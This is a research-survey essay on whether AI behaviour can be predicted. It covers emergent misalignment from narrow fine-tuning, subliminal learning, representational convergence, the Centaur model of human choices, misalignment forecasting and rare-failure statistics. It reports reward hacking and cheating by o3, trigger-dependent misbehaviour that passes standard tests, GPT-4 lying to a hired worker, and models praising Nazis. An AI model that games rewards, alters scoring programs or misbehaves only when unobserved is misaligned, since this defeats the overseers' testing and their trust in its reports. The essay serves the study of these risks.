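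If the broad lesson spreads because no example contradicts it, adding good answers to the training data should make it spread less. Betley and colleagues cite research that supports this, in which a model became broadly misaligned only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples.

This explanation may also account for the comparison in which users asked for insecure code. A model that already does what users ask has little to learn from those examples, so training on them should change it less. The explanation is also compatible with the persona explanation, because becoming a reckless character might be the easy, broad change that training produces.

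### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour decreases as questions become less like the training data. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain, since a villain should misbehave whatever the question.

They took 822 questions from people's conversations with chatbots, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. For each question, they recorded the list of numbers in a middle layer of the model before its fine-tuning, and compared it with the average list for the prompts in the training data:

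distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, questions at a smaller distance tended to get more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no correlation (−0.07), so the nearer questions were not already getting more harmful answers.

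The figure of −0.73 overstates how easy prediction is, because Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. Distance also did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random token to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, even though the question's meaning stayed the same.

The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues wrote the same material as code instead of advice, models trained on it gave about half as many misaligned answers on average. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect with number sequences. They asked GPT-4o to continue the sequences while being "evil and misaligned", and many of the numbers it added had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then trained another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction.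 This copy gave misaligned answers mostly when the questions had the same layout as the training examples.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also prompted models to act as an evil character, without fine-tuning them. Across the four models they tested, the correlation with distance averaged close to zero but varied widely. This is evidence against a complete change of character, but it doesn't rule out a character that the model adopts more strongly the closer a question is to its training.

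A measure of distance can help a developer decide which questions to test first. But it doesn't explain why training a model on insecure code can also lead it to praise Nazis, when it could have learned only to be careless.

### How common is emergent misalignment?

The best-known results come from OpenAI's models, but the effect is much less consistent in open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to cause misalignment. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

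The eight models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions at an average rate of 0.00. Other tests of the same models showed that the training had caused some increase in discrimination.

Model size does not clearly explain the differences. Betley and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and effect. The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study changed least, which might mean that newer models are more resistant. However, the fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may be why that model hardly changed.

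Some of the measured misalignment may be due to general damage from fine-tuning. Ministral 3 14B, which changed most, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular artistic tastes and 4.52% after training on crude toilet humour. So a rate of a few per cent doesn't show that a model has learned bad intentions from its training data. Unusual training of any kind may weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

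Harmless training does not always do this. Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on good answers to the same questions, and these hardly changed.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether to count a score exactly on the threshold. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of this size make it hard to compare studies that report rates of a few per cent. They matter less for the rates of 20% and 50% in OpenAI's models, especially as the original GPT-4o scored zero under the same rules.

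Whether a misaligned model appears to recover with further training also depends on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the apparent recovery from a few good examples came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the lengths were evened out, the model could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

### When the narrow lesson is cheating

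Few developers would train a product on insecure code, but many reward cheating by accident. Domingues and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment. In one, the models learned to cheat on harmless tasks. In the other, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, they learned to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. The effect is therefore relevant to cases such as the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI found that it had reinforced complicated kinds of cheating.

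The persona explanation suggests a precaution that researchers call inoculation prompting, in which developers change the instructions in the training examples to request the unwanted behaviour. The model still learns from the same actions, but these no longer suggest a dishonest character, much as a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. The examples in which users asked for insecure code worked this way, and the models trained on them did not become broadly misaligned.

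The instructions matter here because they are part of the training. When METR told o3 not to cheat, the model had already been trained, and the instructions made little difference.

Inoculation prompting may teach a model to behave well in some situations and badly in others. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Domingues and colleagues, found that some common remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a certain trigger. Betley and colleagues had already trained models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Someone who tests such a model without the trigger will conclude that it is safe.

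### A preference that passes through numbers

People can usually see what is wrong with insecure code or bad medical advice. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, training data that looks harmless still passes a preference from one model to another.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They never gave the student the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was sometimes much more likely to answer "cat" than it had been before fine-tuning.

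Training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere because the same weights affect many behaviours. Suppose a tiny model's preference for cats equals a weight *p*, and its preference for the digit 7 equals *p* + *q*. Both weights start at 0. The teacher is a copy of this model with *p* raised to 1, which strengthens both preferences. The student is another copy that starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to write 7s as often as the teacher, which requires *p* + *q* = 1. Both weights affect the 7s equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student's preference for cats has now risen to half the teacher's, although none of its training examples involved cats.

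This depends on the shared starting point. If the student had started with *q* at 2, it would have written too many 7s. Training would have lowered both weights by 0.5, leaving *p* at −0.5, a dislike of cats.

The argument also works for larger networks, as long as the teacher has changed only slightly from the shared starting point. Suppose the student's loss is half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. To compare the changes in the two models, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products, which is what the dots mean here. After the student's first small step:

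student's change · teacher's change ≈ step size × (slope of the output · teacher's change)²

A square can't be negative, so to a close approximation this step never moves the student away from the teacher. It usually brings the student a little closer, whatever the training examples are about.

The argument fits Nief and colleagues' experiment only loosely, because their teacher got its preference from a prompt and not from a change in its weights. The effect was also fragile. They mostly used a common method of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Preferences passed on best when this addition was of medium size, and the best size differed between animals. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. This may be because the change was spread over more weights. In the tiny model, if 99 other weights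 also affected the 7s, each weight would need to rise by only 0.01, and the liking for cats would hardly change.

The prompt mattered just as much. Before training, the Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, the rate was as high as 50.4% if the prompt still began with the sentence used in training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". With no such prompt, it was about 13%. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to what the network calculated at the word "Qwen". (Putting "Claude" in its place for both training and testing made the effect stronger, with a peak of 75.8%.)

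Human pupils pick up their teachers' enthusiasms from what they see and hear, but they don't come to love cats by copying out random numbers written by a cat lover. A teacher and a pupil have different brains, so even if a love of cats did affect the teacher's choice of numbers, learning to imitate those numbers would not recreate the same connections in the pupil's brain.

Developers often train one model on another's answers, and removing everything objectionable from those answers may not stop the second model from picking up the first one's preferences. Nief and colleagues' findings suggest that a preference is unlikely to spread far this way in open models. The risk is harder to judge for OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its fine-tuning service works.

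## Does becoming more like people make AI systems predictable?

Models learn in some ways that people don't, but most of what a language model learns comes from text that people wrote, so models could become more like people as they improve. Users could then predict a model's behaviour by asking what a person would do. People seem to be best at predicting things that resemble them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, mention a study of four economic games in which participants predicted other people's choices better than those of an artificial agent with matched statistics.

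Models already share some human weaknesses. The wording of a question sways both models and people, and both can mix up the colours and shapes of objects they see at the same time. If the persona selection model is right, an assistant is also a character built from human writing, so ordinary knowledge of human character should help to predict its behaviour.

### Do networks come to represent the world in the same way?

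*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general argument for growing likeness. A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers it computes for that input. The paper proposes that networks with different designs and training data are converging on the same representation, because all their data comes from the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats pictures and text as such shadows.

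Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. One example of similarity to people is that language models trained only on text represent colours as similar or different in roughly the way people perceive them.

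The lists from two networks may differ in length, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest, and did the same for its caption in the language model:

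score = number of neighbours in both sets / 10

Huh and colleagues then averaged this score over all the pictures. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 0.01, so the agreement is real, but they left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or large differences that still need explaining.

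Later tests mostly found less convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together. Some common measures still showed similarity, especially for networks that use longer lists of numbers to represent each item. Researchers also often report only the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 30-layer model with a 40-layer one gives 1,200 pairs of layers, so some will match well by chance. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects, the convergence on measures of overall similarity largely disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items near each other.

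Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours are not very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will both pair them. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. With a collection of 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in such large collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

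The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that newer ones, which do better on reasoning tests, agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

The dispute isn't over. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no agreement on what the networks are converging to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examined how representations affect a model's output by finding, for each word, the direction of change inside the model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, calculated from some of the words, roughly matched one model's directions to another's,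 even for words not used to calculate it.

If a model broadly agrees with people about which things are alike, we can predict that it will treat a dog more like a wolf than like a lorry. Broad agreement is much less help in predicting the failures that surprise people, because these often depend on details, such as a faint pattern in an image or an unusual exception to a rule. AI models can also become more like each other without becoming more like people, and they may then make more of the same mistakes.

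### Teaching vision models what people find similar

Developers can deliberately train AI systems to be more like people. Robbins and colleagues describe experiments in which people see three images and say which two objects are most alike, for example whether a mug is more like a glass or a bowl. Developers then include these judgements in a vision model's training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2025. They trained one model to imitate people's similarity judgements, then used it to retrain other vision models. They reported that the retrained models matched people's similarity judgements more closely and performed better on images unlike those in their training data.

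Training AI systems to see more as people do could make their errors easier to foresee, even if it didn't make them rarer. Robbins and colleagues use the example of a hairless Sphynx cat. A system that relies on texture may mistake the cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled grey skin. A more humanlike system might still call it a tiger, but probably not an elephant, and a user can more easily guard against the tiger error.

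However, people's judgements of similarity depend on what they are doing. Someone packing a box puts a mug wherever it fits, but in the kitchen the same person puts it with the glasses. A model trained on judgements from one setting may learn only how people judge similarity in that setting. A model that does better on unfamiliar images makes fewer errors, but it would take an experiment like the one in which people watched moon landings to find out whether people can predict the errors that remain.

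### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues built Centaur, the most direct attempt at a human-like model. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened up to that point.

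Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, which corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (*e*^−0.44). Llama without the fine-tuning gave it about 56%, and the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments gave it about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

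Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another offered three options in a game that had two in training. Centaur gave people's choices a probability of about 60% in the first and 66% in the second, in both cases more than Llama or a specialised model did. Binz and colleagues also tested it on logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training. There it gave people's answers a probability of about 19%, only slightly more than Llama's 15%. Questions on that test normally have five options, and if these did too, spreading the probability evenly would have given 20%.

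Binz and colleagues also found that the fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity match human brain activity more closely, although they had trained it only on choices.

### What the critics found

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds of a game with two buttons and keeps pressing the one that pays out more often. After round 50 the other button starts paying out more often, and the person notices and switches after round 54. A program that always predicts the same button as last time is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays the game itself by the same rule, it keeps pressing its first button for all 100 rounds, whichever one pays out more often.

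Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play such a game. It switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting choices, which came from a standard learning formula and not from people, but it switched more as it should. Centaur also took a card-sorting test that was not in its training, in which the rule changes without warning, and made far more mistakes than people do. It kept to the old rule for too long and also lost track of the right one.

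Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own and reported human-like results. In a game where people explore more when they have more turns left, they found that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found no sign that Centaur explored more when it had more turns left in the same game. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. A single summary of a model's behaviour is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to judge whether it will act like a person.

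Other critics asked what Centaur's predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialised models came from patterns in people's earlier choices. It still beat those models without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks tested.

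Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. Their test is less damaging than it sounds, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices. Anyone who read an order to press J, followed by a record of someone pressing other keys, would reasonably expect that person to keep ignoring the order. Centaur also predicted best when it had the real instructions, so it did use them. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought the test shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's supporters but did not refute their wider programme.

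A model that relies mainly on someone's earlier choices has little to base its predictions on when the task is new. It may also lack limits that everyone has. According to Science (2025), critics noted that Centaur could recall far more digits and respond far faster than people can. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that, without such basic limits, it behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment changes slightly or the instructions are absurd.

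Centaur may be useful even though it imitates people imperfectly. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it in place of people in 50 experiments to develop theories of how people choose, then compared the theories with ten experiments on real people. The paper reports that theories developed this way can carry over to people. This use of Centaur is reasonable because the experiments on people can catch its mistakes.

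### Do larger models guess the same words as people?

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if networks and brains are converging on one representation of the world, larger language models should match brain activity more closely. They might also match people's behaviour more closely. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested whether they do on the task language models are trained on, guessing the next word.

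Jacobs and Grobol used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with one word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". They compared these answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of open models that were trained on the same text but differ in size.

Larger models generally matched people's guesses better, but the highest correlation was a modest 0.49. When about three in four people guessed the same word, the model typically gave it a probability of only about 25%.

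On another measure, larger models have become less like people. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use a model's probabilities to estimate reading times. Earlier research found that larger models give worse estimates than smaller ones. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that larger models depend more on meaning and less on which words often occur together. Guessing a missing word draws on meaning, but reading may depend more on familiar word sequences.

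The largest Pythia model in the study had only 2.8 billion weights, and none of the models had the later training that chatbots receive, so the results may not hold for current systems. But they do show that models don't become more human-like in every way as they grow, since a larger model can write more like a person yet be a worse guide to how people read.

### The same answer by another method

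A model can also give the same answers as people but reach them differently. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly without carrying. Similarly, a player of the number game who is thinking of the even numbers can still be right about every power of two.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting a fine-tuned model's success in experiments. If a test resembles the training data, a high score may show only that the model has learned what people do in that kind of test. Tests in unfamiliar conditions are more informative because two different methods that agree on ordinary cases are more likely to give different results there.

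Partial likeness can even make matters worse, if it leads people to check less. Suppose that in 20% of cases an assistant makes a choice its user would reject. The user checks everything and catches nine out of ten of these choices, so they get through in 2% of cases. A later version makes such choices in only 4% of cases, but the user now trusts it as a colleague and stops checking. Bad choices then get through in all of those cases, twice as often as before.

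### Should people describe AI systems in human terms?

Describing a system with words such as "knows", "wants" and "lies" is a quick way to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. A player facing a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen. The prediction works whether or not the program wants anything in the way a person does.

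A human term can also suggest far more than the evidence supports. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, had gone to a website where people hire workers for odd jobs. He said that when the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls the story "wildly misleading" and points to the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center's experiment.

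GPT-4's answer was false, and "lied" is a natural word for it. When a person lies to get past a security check, we assume that they chose to be there and have a purpose of their own, which they may pursue again. In an experiment, though, researchers set the model's task and provide its tools. To predict whether the model will do something similar elsewhere, we need to know what the researchers told it and what tools they gave it.

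Each human term brings several predictions with it, and some can hold while others fail:

| Description | What it rightly predicts | What it wrongly predicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 knew that its user didn't want it to cheat | It said so when asked | It would stop when told to |
| An assistant learned from a correction | It gets the point right for the rest of the conversation | It will get it right the next day |
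| A fine-tuned GPT-3 model knew who composed a piece of music | It could complete the fact in the order it was trained on | It could give the same fact in reverse |

Avoiding human terms altogether would be impractical and could hide real patterns. A developer who refused to think of an assistant as having a character would have had less reason to expect that training it on insecure code could change its answers about marriage. It seems better to treat each term as a guess and test the predictions that matter. If a company says its model "understands" a safety rule, a user can ask whether the model merely states the rule or also follows it under pressure.

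Systems can also be predictable without being at all like people. A pocket calculator is predictable, and so is some of the behaviour of much more complicated systems. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-4 would have trouble with rare tasks that a person would have found no harder than the common ones. A Go player who has learned the ring attack can predict that an unprepared program will let its stones be captured, without knowing what it would be like to make that mistake. Both predictions came from studying the system's training or its past games. Even a perfect imitation of a person would not be fully predictable, since people often misjudge each other, as they did in the lunar lander game.

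## How well can AI behaviour be forecast?

Most forecasts of AI behaviour start either from a system's training or from its past behaviour. For example, a developer about to train a model might try to predict from the training data how that data will affect the model, while a hospital about to use a finished model might try to predict from test results how it will handle cases the tests left out.

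### What researchers expected

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave elsewhere, surprised its discoverers. They found it by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, told 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not know the team had already found something surprising. He also knew of no theory that had predicted emergent misalignment.

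Evans calls this "a little survey", and surprise ratings are a rough test of foresight. Someone who gave a result a 10% chance might rate it highly surprising, yet their forecast would have been much better than that of someone who had never considered it. But the wider record is consistent with the survey. Betley and colleagues know of nobody who predicted this kind of behaviour. Soligo and colleagues, who later argued that the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one, cite the survey as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what models learn from training examples.

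The current explanations for the result, such as the idea that the model takes on a reckless character, all came after it. They make the result look almost obvious, but fitting a known result is an easier test of an explanation than predicting a new one.

Testing the training on a cheaper model first would not have helped much either. When Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no emergent misalignment and GPT-3.5 showed very little. A careful developer could have tested GPT-4o-mini, seen nothing wrong, and gone on to train GPT-4o.

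### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasters can predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each question names a model, a set of fine-tuning examples and a kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that the fine-tuning will make that behaviour clearly more common. The test has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 sets of examples and 16 kinds of behaviour.

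To find out what actually happened, the researchers fine-tuned the models, gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, and asked each question 20 times. In one question, a student is writing a paper on climate change and will judge the assistant's advice by how many relevant references it includes. The bad option is to include many references whether or not they are relevant. The researchers counted an increase in a behaviour only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

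The final test covered the five most capable models, on sets of examples that the forecaster had not seen. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and is about to train a better one.

Chen and colleagues first put the questions to 17 leading language models, which did badly. They then built a forecaster from four signals:

- how often this kind of behaviour had appeared after earlier fine-tuning
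- how consistently the new examples push towards this behaviour
- how strongly the examples push towards whichever bad behaviour they favour most
- how often the model already chose the bad option before fine-tuning

A language model reads a sample of the examples and writes a report, from which the second and third signals come. A simple formula then turns the four signals into a probability *p*, with weights *w* fitted to the earlier results:

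log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × signal 1 + *w*₂ × signal 2 + *w*₃ × signal 3 + *w*₄ × signal 4

The ranking score in this table is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the bad behaviour appeared than to one where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked about its own fine-tuning | 0.45 |
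| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 17 leading models | 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.79 |
| The four signals combined by the formula | 0.80 |

Once GPT-5.6 Sol had the signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the behaviour appeared, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The bad behaviour appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The formula scored 0.134, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%.

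The formula did better than anything else Chen and colleagues tried, including a forecaster that was given the results of weaker models after the same training. It is still far too inaccurate to serve as a safety check. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, it was right 69.7% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time for each outcome, and a developer ran it on 1,000 cases of which 220 would go wrong, it would flag 154 of those and miss 66. It would also flag 234 of the 780 harmless cases, so about three in five flags would be false.

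The formula's weights help explain why the forecasts work. Almost all the weight falls on the third signal, which is the same whichever behaviour is being forecast. A set of examples that pushes hard towards one kind of misconduct tends to bring out several kinds, as emergent misalignment would lead one to expect. The method's main weakness as a guide to surprises is that it relies on knowing what to look for. The researchers chose the third signal because other people had already discovered emergent misalignment, and they asked about 16 kinds of behaviour from a list. A forecaster built in the same way in 2024 would have had neither the signal nor much reason to ask about Nazis when testing a model trained on code. Chen and colleagues suggest that future forecasters could predict whether training will cause any misbehaviour at all, which would remove the need for a list.

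The results so far cover only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning, which probably produced o3's cheating. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's signals to find and remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining examples did best or tied for best. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, their misbehaviour score rose by 0.09, compared with 0.13 when nothing had been removed, a difference within the margin of error.

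The test sensibly has a separate question for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. A developer with a correct forecast of the overall rate might therefore still look for the wrong problem.

### Clues inside the model before fine-tuning

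A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others, and researchers can partly predict which ones before the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave questions to models that had not yet had any bad training and recorded the network's activity on each question before it began to answer. They measured this activity along 150 random directions and fitted a formula to predict from these measurements how harmless each answer would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores. It worked both with the chat model they later fine-tuned and with the pretrained model it was built from.

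So something about how a model represents a question before the training affects how much the training will worsen the answer. Li and colleagues' finding that questions close to the training examples got more harmful answers also suggests this. But the forecast is limited, because Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the model after fine-tuning to fit the formula, so they had to create the misaligned model first. A developer can then use the method to identify which further questions to worry about, but not to decide whether to go ahead with the training.

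The question alone can't fully explain how much fine-tuning spoils an answer either. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on bad financial advice didn't spoil the same answers by the same amount as fine-tuning it on insecure code.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread further from tasks that the model had already learned well. This would be a useful warning sign, since developers can measure beforehand how well a model has learned a task, but the finding comes from only six artificial tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for any stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

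### Ability profiles

Developers can test a finished model, but it is hard to know from the results how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. Voudouris, writing about work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, retells a story from 1892 about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch with its paw. Watching the cat open the same door repeatedly would not show whether it understood the latch or had learned by trial and error. If it understood the latch, it should be able to open a slightly different door, but if it had learned by trial and error, almost any change might defeat it.

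Several language models were given a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and correctly inferred that someone who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When the story was changed so that the bag was transparent, they still answered "chocolate", even though the person could see the popcorn.

An average score has the same fault. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but using that figure as a forecast means giving the easiest problem the same chance of success as the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates what each question demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Some scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, and some are for knowledge of a field. One, called atypicality, rates how unlikely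 the question is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, since a model may have memorised a common question. Another rates volume, because a model that gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. For each model and each scale, they fitted a curve like the one in Dreyfuss and Raux's model, with an added number *s* for how steeply it falls:

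chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (ability − demand)))

The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, as long as the question does not demand more on another scale. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If *s* were 1, it would correctly answer 91% of questions at level 2 and 33% at level 5.

The 18 abilities make up the AI model's profile. An AI model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. The teacher in Dreyfuss and Raux's model makes the same kind of inference but uses only one scale. Relying on a single scale is one reason people are misled when an AI model solves a hard problem and then fails an easy one. The second problem may be easy on the scale they have in mind but demanding on another.

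Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. The programs' average ranking score, weighted towards the better models, was 0.84. It was 0.81 on kinds of task the programs had not been trained on and 0.75 on whole collections of tests they had not been trained on. A Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell more on new tasks and much more on new collections. It also took 300 hours on a graphics chip for each model, while the small program took four seconds once the questions had been rated.

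The probabilities were also reliable on average. They were off by about one percentage point on familiar kinds of question and about four on new collections of questions. A company could use the probabilities to hand a question to a person whenever the predicted chance of success falls below a set limit.

These are good results for forecasts that take so little compute, but users of 2026 models should be careful with them. The most accurate system tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and accuracy on new collections fell mainly for reasoning models, which now matter most. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves little to distinguish the questions a strong model gets right from those it gets wrong. The questions were also all text, and most had a definite answer. Such a profile can predict whether a model is able to find a bug, but not whether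 it will try to alter the scoring program instead.

The scales may also not measure what their names suggest. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that a test which works well for people may rely on assumptions that are false for a machine, because the machine can memorise answers or find a shortcut. A model that scores 4 on a scale named after a human ability may have reached that score without using that ability. The forecasts can still be accurate if the names are wrong, since they depend only on whether the ratings predict success. But a user who reads "mind modelling: 4" and concludes that the model will handle an upset customer is making an untested forecast.

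### Failures too rare to see in testing

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every million uses, independently each time. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a model fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 tests is 0.1%, so the model will almost certainly pass. Over a million uses, the chance is 63%. Over ten million, which a popular chatbot can reach in a day, it is over 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten failures.

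Running more tests rules out rare failures only slowly. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the model would have to pass about three million tests in a row.

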